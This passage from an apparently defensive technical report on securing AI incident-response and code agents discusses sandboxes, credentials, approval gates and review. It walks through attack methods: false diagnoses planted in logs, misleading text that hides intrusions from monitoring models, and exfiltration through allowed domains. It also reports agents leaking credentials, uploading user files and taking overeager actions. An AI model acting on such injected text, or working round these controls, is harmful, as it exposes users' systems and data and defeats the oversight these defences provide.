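Shah's first recommendation is to limit an agent to reading logs and describing resources. Such an agent, Shah writes, cannot be exploited for privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than it was given) or for running foreign code, whatever text it reads. This is the best argument for read-only access, and it applies to any model. Llama without the command tools would be as safe in this respect as Claude Sonnet, because the surrounding program would have no operation to perform. The exception is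 a leaked credential, which an attacker could use to escalate privileges.

### Plausible explanations instead of orders

Pasquini and colleagues, whose log-based attacks on incident agents were discussed earlier, instead counted an attack as successful as soon as the agent submitted the remedy the attacker wanted, whether or not anyone carried it out. Their results are therefore directly relevant to agents that only report, even though the agents they tested could also run commands.

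The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study is an outsider who can reach only the target's public website. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses, which inputs end up in the logs, or whether a human reviews the agent's proposals. The attacker first runs an ordinary scan to learn what software the site uses. An automated tool then sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in many different fields, so that some of it reaches the logs. On one test application, a social network, 120 requests left 29 telemetry entries containing the text. These errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker may be able to choose when it runs.

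The text gives a believable cause for the errors and a remedy that would leave the system insecure: installing software from a source the attacker controls, going back to a version with a known vulnerability, or weakening a security setting. It offers the agent a quick way to complete its task instead of telling it to abandon the task. The researchers call this technique "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to earn their reward by taking shortcuts.

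For comparison, they put the same kind of remedy after each of ten well-known injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and ran each three times in the configuration easiest to attack. None worked. In 53.6% of runs the agent recognised the text as malicious, and in 42.9% it ignored it. An order to change task stands out in a log, and developers have trained models to resist such orders, whereas a proposed cause and remedy is what an incident agent is looking for.

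The main experiment tested each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and the three remedies five times, for 180 runs in all. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs. It worked least often, at 82%, on a hotel booking application where the attacker's text could enter only as part of a web address, which garbled it. GPT-4o accepted the false remedy in 96% of runs and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. When the agent ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

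Both models are now several generations old, and the difference between them suggests that current models would do better, though how much better is unknown. The basic weakness remains. In November 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still described telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing than the attacker had. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the explanation, though the planted text hadn't mentioned it. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the proposed fix as a result.

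One countermeasure is to check different kinds of telemetry against each other. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes measuring how far metrics, traces and logs disagree and treating the evidence as consistent only when the disagreement is below a set threshold. This should catch a log entry about errors that never happened. It would probably miss the attack above, because the attacker causes real errors, so the metrics and logs agree about what went wrong and only the explanation is false. The paper acknowledges that sensors may agree and still be wrong.

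### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces outsider-supplied text before the agent sees it. It relies on software writing most log entries by filling a few values into fixed templates.

Before deploying the agent, the defender runs the attackers' scanning tool against the application, with a harmless marker string in place of the false diagnosis. Outsiders can fill any field where the marker appears. A language model then writes a pattern that recognises each such entry and picks out the field. When the agent requests telemetry, the shield replaces the contents of these fields with labels. In the shop's logs, a rejected code might become "discount_code#12", and the same code always gets the same label. The engineer can still read the original logs, which are unchanged.

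The researchers repeated their attacks with the shield in place, and none succeeded. This is a strong result against those attacks, but nobody had designed them to evade the shield. An attacker who knew about it would look for a field that the setup had missed. The researchers think such a field would be hard to find, because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually can't. However, a new release can add log messages, so the shop would have to repeat the setup before every deployment, including the one at 14:00. The patterns may also miss telemetry without a regular structure, and the shield doesn't protect against a malicious tool or a poisoned document.

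The attacker can also still cause errors. A flood of failed requests still raises an alert and appears in the metrics, and an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from the numbers alone. But the attacker can no longer suggest what the agent should do about the errors.

Replacing the text might also make the agent worse at its job. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the defence didn't hurt normal performance, which is a fair conclusion but rests on a small test. Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks three times each, with no attack under way. It completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. It failed every run of five tasks both with and without the defence, so those tasks couldn't have shown any loss. All 12 tasks involved either a wrong port setting or an unregistered database user, and neither fault depends on what a customer typed.

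With the shield, the telemetry agent would still see a run of rejected codes followed by connection timeouts, which is enough to diagnose the shop's fault. If only codes with an accented letter had caused the leak, the shield's labels would have hidden the pattern, and the engineer would have had to find it in the original logs. That trade-off seems acceptable in most incidents, since the engineer can look up the few values that matter.

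### A wrong verdict from a model without tools

A model with no tools can still give a wrong answer. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studies this case in security monitoring, where a model reads logs and judges whether they show an attack. The model can't run commands, query anything or delete evidence. The attacker, again an outsider, wants the model to overlook an intrusion and can put misleading text in the same request as the intrusion.

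Researchers asked GPT-4o mini to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 200 entries, 120 of them malicious. They added four kinds of misleading text to the malicious entries: direct orders, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and orders disguised as encoded data.

Direct orders never got the model to label a malicious entry as benign, which fits what Pasquini and colleagues found. With no defence in place, false claims to speak for a security administrator succeeded in 68% of cases. Summaries were even more vulnerable, and text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict distorted 96% of them. The distorted summaries rarely called the entry benign and more often left out the attack or played it down, so software that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. When the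 model was asked to recommend a response, the most effective text led it to advise no action on a real attack in 39% of cases.

The researchers tried three defences: marking each field as untrusted data, marking the fields and deleting suspicious phrases, and marking the fields and restricting the model to fixed answers. The share of successful attacks, averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average makes the defence look more effective than it is, because it includes kinds of text that rarely worked and that a sensible attacker would avoid. Even with fixed answers, the most effective text still succeeded in 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. For false claims of authority in the labelling task, fixed answers did worse than marking the fields alone, which cut the success rate to 15%. The study covers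 one small model and artificial logs, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

These results are compatible with Shah's statement about read-only agents, because the two concern different harms. An agent without tools for making changes can't give an attacker new permissions, but it can fail to report an attacker who already has some. This failure is also harder to catch than the false remedies in Pasquini and colleagues' study. An approval gate (a step at which an action waits for an authorised person) may stop a false remedy before anyone carries it out, but a false all-clear proposes no action for anyone to review.

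Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a person review the case before a model's verdict stops an alert from being escalated, and that the model cite the specific fields that support any finding of "benign". The shop already follows part of this advice. Its 5% rule calls the engineer's phone directly when it starts the coordinator, and the telemetry agent has no permission to silence it.

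## Code agents that work in a sandbox and propose changes

The shop's code agent has to write code to be useful, so the shop can't restrict it to a read-only credential. The shop can still limit where the agent's changes go. Repairing the checkout page takes four separate permissions: writing code in a sandbox, pushing a branch to the code host, merging the branch into the main code, and deploying the result. People often call all four "write access", so a team that grants "write access" may give the agent more permissions than it intended.

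### Four rights and the credentials behind them

When the coordinator passes on the diagnosis, the code agent already has a copy of the checkout repository in its sandbox. It starts the service with a throwaway database, enters an invalid discount code and sees that the service doesn't return a connection. It then changes the code so that the service always returns the connection, and adds the missing test. None of this needs a credential for the shop's systems. If an attacker has misled the agent, the damage so far is some bad code in an environment that the shop will delete.

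Pushing a branch, which copies it to the code host, requires a token. A token that can write to a repository can usually write to every branch in it, including the main one. The team therefore needs a rule on the host that protects the main branch, or a program outside the sandbox that does the pushing and accepts only one branch name, and preferably both.

| Right | What happens to the checkout fix | Credential | Holder |
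|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the sandbox | The agent edits the connection code and adds a test | None for the shop's systems | Nobody |
| Push a branch | The branch and the pull request appear on the code host | Token for the checkout repository | A program outside the sandbox |
| Merge | The fix joins the main code | Account with merge right | The on-call engineer |
| Deploy | The new version replaces the faulty one | Cloud credential for the checkout service | The release pipeline, which the engineer starts |

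The release pipeline is the software that builds and installs new versions. Many teams set theirs to deploy whatever reaches the main code, so the right to merge includes the right to deploy. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* separates these rights with two approvals, one after the security scans and one just before production. The second approval takes time during an outage, but it gives the team a last chance to stop a change that somebody merged too quickly.

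An attacker doesn't have to acquire these rights in order. Whoever holds the cloud credential can install any version of the checkout service without a branch, a pull request or a reviewer. A strict merge rule therefore gives little protection if a less guarded process can reach that credential.

Some companies use separate agents for diagnosis and repair. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the error-monitoring company Sentry paired its debugging agent, Seer, with a Claude agent that writes the patch and opens the pull request. Anthropic's platform keeps the repository token for such an agent in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches the token when a request needs it.

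### Inside Azure SRE Agent's sandbox

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's incident agent for its own cloud, runs its tools, including file operations and shell commands, in a sandbox made from a micro VM (a small virtual machine). The program that runs the model and chooses tools is in a separate environment. It can reach the sandbox only through structured requests and has no direct access to the sandbox's files or processes. Taking over the sandbox doesn't by itself give a malicious test control of the program, but the test can still influence the program through the results it returns, because the model reads them.

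Microsoft describes a tool call roughly as follows:

1. The model asks for a tool, and the request goes to the sandbox.
2. The sandbox starts a new process with its own environment variables.
3. The identity sidecar, a separate service that manages credentials, issues a short-lived token for the call.
4. The request leaves through a proxy, which checks every outgoing connection and allows only known service domains.
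5. The result goes back to the model, and the sandbox ends the process along with any others it started.

Running each tool call in a fresh process prevents the leak of environment variables that Li and colleagues found in coding agents, because no call can read another's environment. But if the sandbox keeps its disk between calls, a hijacked call could still alter a script that a later call runs.

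The sandbox also comes with more than 700 Python packages and doesn't allow arbitrary new ones. This stops a misled agent from installing malicious packages, but the agent may also be unable to reproduce a fault that depends on a package outside the collection.

A token for a single tool call works once, while a token for the agent's managed identity (the account it acts under in Azure) lasts about an hour.

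Microsoft claims that this arrangement makes credential theft "structurally impossible", but its own description leaves some doubt. In one place the sidecar issues the token to the tool process, and in another the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. Hostile code in the tool process could try to copy a token the process receives, but the sandbox contains no token to copy if only the proxy has it. The two descriptions may apply to different tools. Microsoft also offers customers with private networks access to credentials through a mounted volume, which looks harder to reconcile with the claim.

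But an attacker may not need to steal a token. Suppose the shop ran on Azure and had given the agent's identity permission to restart servers. An attacker who controlled the model's output could request a restart of a healthy payment server. The sidecar would issue a genuine token, the proxy would detect a known Azure address, and Azure would confirm that the identity had permission, all as designed. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because the agent can get a new one with another call. They are still useful because they stop the attacker from taking a token and using it later from somewhere else.

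The damage from a hijacked call therefore depends mostly on the permissions the customer gives the identity and on whether the customer has chosen a mode in which changes wait for approval. Data can also leak from parts of the product unrelated to the sandbox. Microsoft's official record *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (April 2026) places one such flaw in a messaging hub in the agent's gateway. That hub is not one of the four components that Microsoft describes as running separately.

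### Three ways of containing Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is unusually frank about what went wrong. The company isolates each of three products in a different way.

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers. The code can't touch the user's computer, and the files disappear when the session ends. Claude Code, the programming tool, works on the developer's own machine, where an operating-system sandbox lets it read files, restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. The developer can approve exceptions. Claude Cowork is meant for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so it runs code in a full virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected and no credentials.

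Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise. A code agent that starts work when an alert fires is closer to Cowork than to Claude Code in this respect, because its user, though an engineer, is busy restarting servers and won't be reading the agent's commands.

The products also differ in whether anything can exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get a command past it. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component had the authority to let anything out. Anthropic later moved the agent's reasoning outside but kept code execution inside, because the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. This seems the better arrangement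 for an incident agent, since the agent can still report the failure if it loses its sandbox.

Anthropic gives several figures to explain why it doesn't rely on people or on the model alone:

- Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The operating-system sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%.
- On a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.
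- Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands instead of the user, catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user wanted. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

These are the company's own measurements, and its newer models may well do better. The figure for repeated attempts is more relevant to the shop than the 0.1%, because anyone who can write to the logs by typing in a discount box can try a hundred times with almost no effort.

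A test inside Anthropic in February 2026 went much worse. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. The shop's code agent is in a similar position because its task comes from the coordinator. If the coordinator has accepted a false remedy from the logs, the code agent receives the attacker's instructions as a legitimate assignment, and the request may look normal. The protections that would still work are keeping credential files out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request.

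An agent can leak data even when its sandbox allows requests only to approved addresses. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, whose proxy allowed requests to Anthropic's own API because the product needs it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account through the API. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now treats allowing a domain as granting access to every function reachable there.

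The shop's code agent has to send its branch to the code host, where an attacker can also open an account. If the proxy checks only the host's name, a compromised agent could push the shop's source code to the attacker's repository with the attacker's token. A safer proxy would also check the repository, the branch and the credential. Azure SRE Agent's list of known service domains may have the same weakness, since anyone can rent storage from Microsoft.

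Anthropic adds that the standard virtual machines and containers held up in all of its products, while the parts it had built itself failed. If a team writes its own proxy for a code agent, its mistakes will probably be in that proxy.

### What a pull request sets off before anyone merges it

A pull request doesn't change the main code until it is merged, but on most code hosts it starts automated tests that run the proposed code. If the machine that runs them holds a database password or a release token, an agent that can push a branch may also be able to use that password or token. In the shop, the new test enters an invalid discount code and counts the open connections, which it can do with a temporary database of invented orders. If the team has given its tests the production database password, a malicious test could read real orders.

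GitHub guards against this in its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. When the agent pushes a change, GitHub treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project. The repository's workflows (its automated jobs, including tests) don't run until a person with write access clicks a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises that person to check changes to the workflow files, which define the jobs, especially carefully.

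Waiting for approval to run Actions workflows slows down the work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting, introduced in March, that removes this wait. GitHub warns that the setting may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Skipping approval may also save less time than it appears to, because the agent already runs the project's tests before it asks for a review. It also scans its code for security faults and leaked secrets unless an administrator has turned those checks off, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). A team can therefore get initial test results without exposing the secrets in its workflows.

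On 21 December 2025 Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added an AI agent to sort the issues (problem reports) that people submitted on GitHub. Anyone could submit an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* describes the agent's repository permissions as limited to reading code and writing to issues. But the agent's job was badly separated from the nightly release job, which had the credentials for publishing new versions. The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time, so somebody who got the agent to run commands could tamper with the cache and wait for the release job to use it.

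The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed another, harmless program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The company explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not trace the intruder's actual steps, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* states that an unknown actor "reportedly" used this route.

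The intruder never changed Cline's source repository, so no rule about merging could have helped. The company has since removed its issue-sorting agents and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials. Its releases no longer depend on a long-lived token, and each one carries a record that links it to a specific commit and workflow run. It also tests whether an old credential still works, even if a dashboard does not list it. The shop's code agent is not open to the public as Cline's was, but the separation matters just as much there. A job that can release software should not use anything the agent's tests write.

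Other agents may also read a pull request before anyone merges it. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that hidden text in a pull request could steer a reviewer's AI assistant, which then acted with the reviewer's permissions. Cybersecurity News' *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google’s AI Agent* (2026) describes a repository in which Google ran one agent for the public's pull requests and issues and a more powerful one for trusted maintainers. Researchers at Pillar Security showed that an attacker could use the weaker agent against the stronger one. According to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), the flaws exposed credentials and allowed tampering with pull requests, and Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab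 workflows create new enterprise security risks* cites tests by Aikido Security that found at least five Fortune 500 companies exposed to similar injections.

Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. If a developer copied a repository to a laptop to review a pull request, opening it in Claude Code could immediately run commands set by the repository. Anthropic now delays reading those settings until the user has answered.

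GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a newer system for running agents in pipelines, designed on the assumption that the agent will misbehave. The agent's container holds no secrets. A proxy outside it has the key for the model, and a gateway has the credentials for tools. The agent can read the repository, but its changes only go into a queue. After the agent has stopped, ordinary software checks the queue for forbidden operations, too many operations (the team might allow three pull requests per run) and unwanted content such as secrets or web addresses. Separate jobs with the necessary permissions then carry out the remaining operations.

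This design suits a code agent well because the agent needs no right to push. The checks can detect a leaked key, but they can't be expected to distinguish a subtle backdoor from a fix. The team can also undo much of the benefit through its configuration. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists merging pull requests among the operations that the later jobs may perform automatically, and a team that enables this in effect gives the agent the right to merge.

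### Rules that allow a proposal and refuse a merge

The code host enforces "propose but not merge" through branch protection, which includes rules that block a merge until the tests pass and another person approves. The shop also needs a rule against direct pushes to the main code, since these would bypass the pull request. The code agent's token must lack administrator rights, because they would let the agent remove the rules.

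GitHub subjects Copilot cloud agent to whatever rules the repository has, and adds several that the agent can't change:

- **Starting work.** Only people with write access to the repository can give the agent a task. It never sees comments from anybody else.
- **Pushing.** The agent can push to a single branch. This is normally a new one whose name begins with "copilot/", but if someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it works on that request's branch. It can't run Git commands such as `git push` directly.
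- **Merging.** The agent opens its pull requests as drafts. It can't mark them as ready for review, approve them or merge them.
- **Approving.** The person who asked for the change can't supply the required approval.

Without the rule on approving, a developer who isn't allowed to approve their own code could have the agent write it and then approve the agent's work. With the rule, the change still needs a second person's approval. During the shop's outage, if the on-call engineer had started the agent from a personal account and the repository required an approval, a colleague would have to provide it. Finding a colleague to do this is much easier in the early afternoon than at three in the morning.

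GitHub also removes hidden text, such as comments that a web page wouldn't display, before the agent reads an issue or a comment. Neither this filter nor the ban on outsiders' comments would protect the shop much, because the attacker's text would arrive through the logs and the coordinator would repeat it as visible text in a task from an authorised account.

Since April 2026 the agent has also signed its commits, the individual changes that make up a branch. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), it can now work in repositories that require signatures, which used to block it entirely. A signature shows that the agent made the change and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether an attacker influenced the agent while it was writing.

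Two recent additions weaken the assumption that every approval comes from a person. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews by Copilot, its AI reviewer, to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. In September, GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval.

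Together these changes appear to let one Copilot agent write a fix and another approve it, so the only person involved is whoever merges it. AWS advises against having an agent review its own code, and warns that even a separate session of the same model can share the author's blind spots. It suggests using a different model where practical. This helps catch honest mistakes but is less effective against injection, because the reviewing agent also reads text that a compromised author may have written. If the shop turned this feature on, it would do well to exclude its workflow files and everything that touches payments, so that a human would still have to review the checkout fix.

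## Human approval between proposal and production

In the checkout shop, a proposal becomes a change to production only when the on-call engineer acts on it. But if the engineer approves proposals without checking them, a compromised agent gains much of the access that its permissions deny it.

### Four conditions for a valid approval

An approval gate is a security boundary if it can stop a harmful change even when an attacker controls the agent proposing it. The approver must have the authority to decide, see the exact change and not be the one who requested it. The system must then run exactly what the approver saw. The approval of the checkout fix could fail to meet any of these conditions.

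If the coordinator posts the fix in the incident channel with an "Approve" button, the application has to check whoever clicks it against a list of approvers. If it accepted a click from anyone in the channel, a well-meaning customer-support employee who can't judge database code could approve the fix after half an hour of answering complaints. An attacker with that employee's chat password could approve it too.

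Suppose an authorised engineer approves a code change based on a message that contains only the agent's summary, "returns the connection after an invalid discount code". The engineer never sees that the code also switches off a check on messages from the payment provider. People can also approve commands without knowing what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. In one, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

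The third failure starts with a false diagnosis written to look normal. The engineer believes it, tells the code agent to write the suggested fix, and approves the result. The code matches the request, so the engineer sees nothing wrong, and the attacker needs to deceive only one person. A colleague who hadn't read the diagnosis might have asked why the fix was needed. In the shop, the coordinator normally assigns the fix, but an engineer who directs the code agent becomes both requester and approver.

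If an engineer approves a pull request at 14:40 and the code agent pushes another commit to the same branch at 14:41, the merge will include code that nobody has read unless branch protection cancels the approval. An approval can also go out of date when the command stays the same. Restarting the checkout servers might be right at 14:10, but if the fix has been deployed by 14:50, a restart would only interrupt customers who are paying, so approvals for commands should expire. OpenAI's incident bot avoids this problem for rollbacks because its pending call executes nothing even after approval.

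### Azure SRE Agent's run modes

In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent proposes a change to Azure, such as restarting a server, and waits for a person to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production incidents, and new agents start in it. But incident response plans, which set how the agent handles certain incidents, default to Autonomous. A team that wants a person to approve production changes has to check the setting on every plan.

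Review mode meets the first two conditions fairly well. Only users with the Administrator role can approve, and the prompt names the action and the server. Whether the requester and approver are different people depends on who holds which role. In an example from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks the agent to repair a broken connection setting, the agent drafts a plan, and an administrator approves it. But administrators can do everything ordinary users can, so an administrator could apparently approve their own request.

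The approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, so Review mode wouldn't stop it from leaking a customer's address in an email.

Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes further rules that can remove the approval step. An administrator can set rules for the whole agent that deny a tool, allow it or require the agent to ask, though in Autonomous mode the agent approves its own "ask" requests. Any user can also add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, and the agent then runs the matching tool immediately, even in Review mode. The junior engineer who can't approve a repair could apparently allow the tool that performs it, unless an administrator has denied that tool for the whole agent. Microsoft suggests the single-conversation rule as a temporary override for an on-call engineer.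 This is useful when no administrator is available, but it also lets one person both request a change and approve it.

### Acting with a person's credentials

The agent's run mode determines whether it must ask for approval. Its Azure permissions are set separately, and Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* lists two levels, Reader and Privileged. A Reader agent can inspect servers and query logs but can't restart anything. Microsoft also lets every agent close alerts and change monitoring settings, so even a Reader agent isn't strictly read-only.

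If the agent lacks a permission, it can borrow a person's. Microsoft calls this acting "on behalf of" the user. If the shop ran on Azure with a Reader agent, a restart would go like this:

1. The agent tries to restart the checkout servers under its own identity.
2. Azure refuses.
3. The agent explains the refusal and offers to run the command again with an administrator's credentials. The button now reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action".
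4. An administrator clicks, and the agent repeats the command with a token that represents that person.

According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the result names the person who granted the permission, and the command still fails if that person isn't allowed to restart the servers either. The fallback works in both run modes, as Microsoft explains:

| Action and mode | Agent has the permission | Agent lacks the permission |
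|---|---|---|
| Read, either mode | Reads | Asks to borrow credentials |
| Change, Review | Asks for approval, then uses its own identity | Asks to borrow credentials |
| Change, Autonomous | Makes the change | Asks to borrow credentials |

The right-hand column shows the reason for the design. The team doesn't have to give the agent a permanent right to restart servers that it might need only twice a year. An attacker who takes over the agent when there is no incident gets only the Reader permissions, even if somebody has left the agent in Autonomous mode.

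The permissions the agent borrows from an administrator can be much broader than the task requires. An administrator who looks after the shop's whole Azure account may also be able to change the payment servers and the customer database. The prompt gives the scope of the borrowed permissions as an Azure service address, such as management.azure.com, through which people manage nearly everything in Azure. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the token for every operation. An administrator who approves one restart may therefore lend the agent far more authority than the team gave it. Microsoft also says the credentials "aren't cached after completion", which is consistent with reusing the token only if "completion" means the end of the whole investigation.

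Microsoft limits what the agent can do with borrowed credentials. The agent rejects all delete commands and all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, and it does not override the customer's resource locks. But Microsoft lists role assignment among the commands the agent can run. If the administrator can assign roles, a compromised agent could use one approval click to give its own identity a permanent role, and it would keep that access after it lost the borrowed credentials.

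### What reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of a coding agent's requests, up from the 93% the company reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text.

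Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a checkout page. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

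People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, and participants had good reason to keep checking because so many requests were bad. An on-call engineer will see far fewer bad proposals, so Anthropic's test with a single dangerous command is more realistic.

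Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among participants without such rules. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the rules didn't make people stricter.

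Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depends on time pressure, trust in the agent, and the importance and consequences of the task. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. Microsoft advises watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching the patterns "you're always approving" to Autonomous. If the team approved them without reading, this switch makes the lack of scrutiny permanent.

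Reviewing a pull request takes more effort than answering a prompt, but people miss a lot in both. In a small user study in *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung et al., 2026), 17 of 21 participants didn't notice vulnerabilities planted in AI-written code, despite having experience in programming and security.

Labelling code as AI-written doesn't clearly help reviewers and can distort their judgement. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at those passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but scanned them no more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults they found. In an experiment reported in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward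 LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals preferred patches labelled as human work, regardless of the patches' technical merit.

Many AI-written changes get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those cases only other agents had commented. So about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded comment from a person, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

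### Automated checks or a person on every change

Anthropic's experiment is the strongest evidence for replacing approval prompts with automated checks. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of those it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. That comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

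Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the classifier switched on. The classifier accounts for little of this result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models without it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a compromised agent can't use those explanations to influence the classifier's decision. To a subagent, the coordinator's instruction looks like a message from the user, so Anthropic runs an extra check when one agent hands work to another. The shop starts its agents separately and would have to add such a check itself.

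The classifier's 83% catch rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but treated an earlier approval as covering the new action, a mistake that a tired engineer could easily make too.

Despite these results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also want people to stay involved. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, they tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests with known bugs from open-source projects. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, listed 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge among its top five comments. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only afterwards, so it would be a valuable second reader. But scores fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, and the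 AI reviewers did worse on pull requests that fix bugs, like the shop's. The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so newer models may have closed some of the gap.

Human involvement does not guarantee safety either. Amazon said in March 2026 that an engineer had contributed to one outage of its shopping site by following inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

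The two positions are closer than they seem, because most prompts have nothing to do with production. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people do think about large, infrequent decisions. The checkout incident needs perhaps three such decisions: a restart, a merge and a deployment. The shop can use software to check the hundreds of commands in the code agent's sandbox and ask the engineer to approve only those three. An automated reviewer can check the pull request before the engineer reads it.

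### Different rules for different actions

Several authors turn this division of labour into fixed tiers. The most detailed scheme is in *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, a guide from Permit.io, which sells authorisation software. Papapanagiotou proposes a shorter one, based on work at Amazon, in *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*.

| Kind of action | Rule | Who advocates it |
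|---|---|---|
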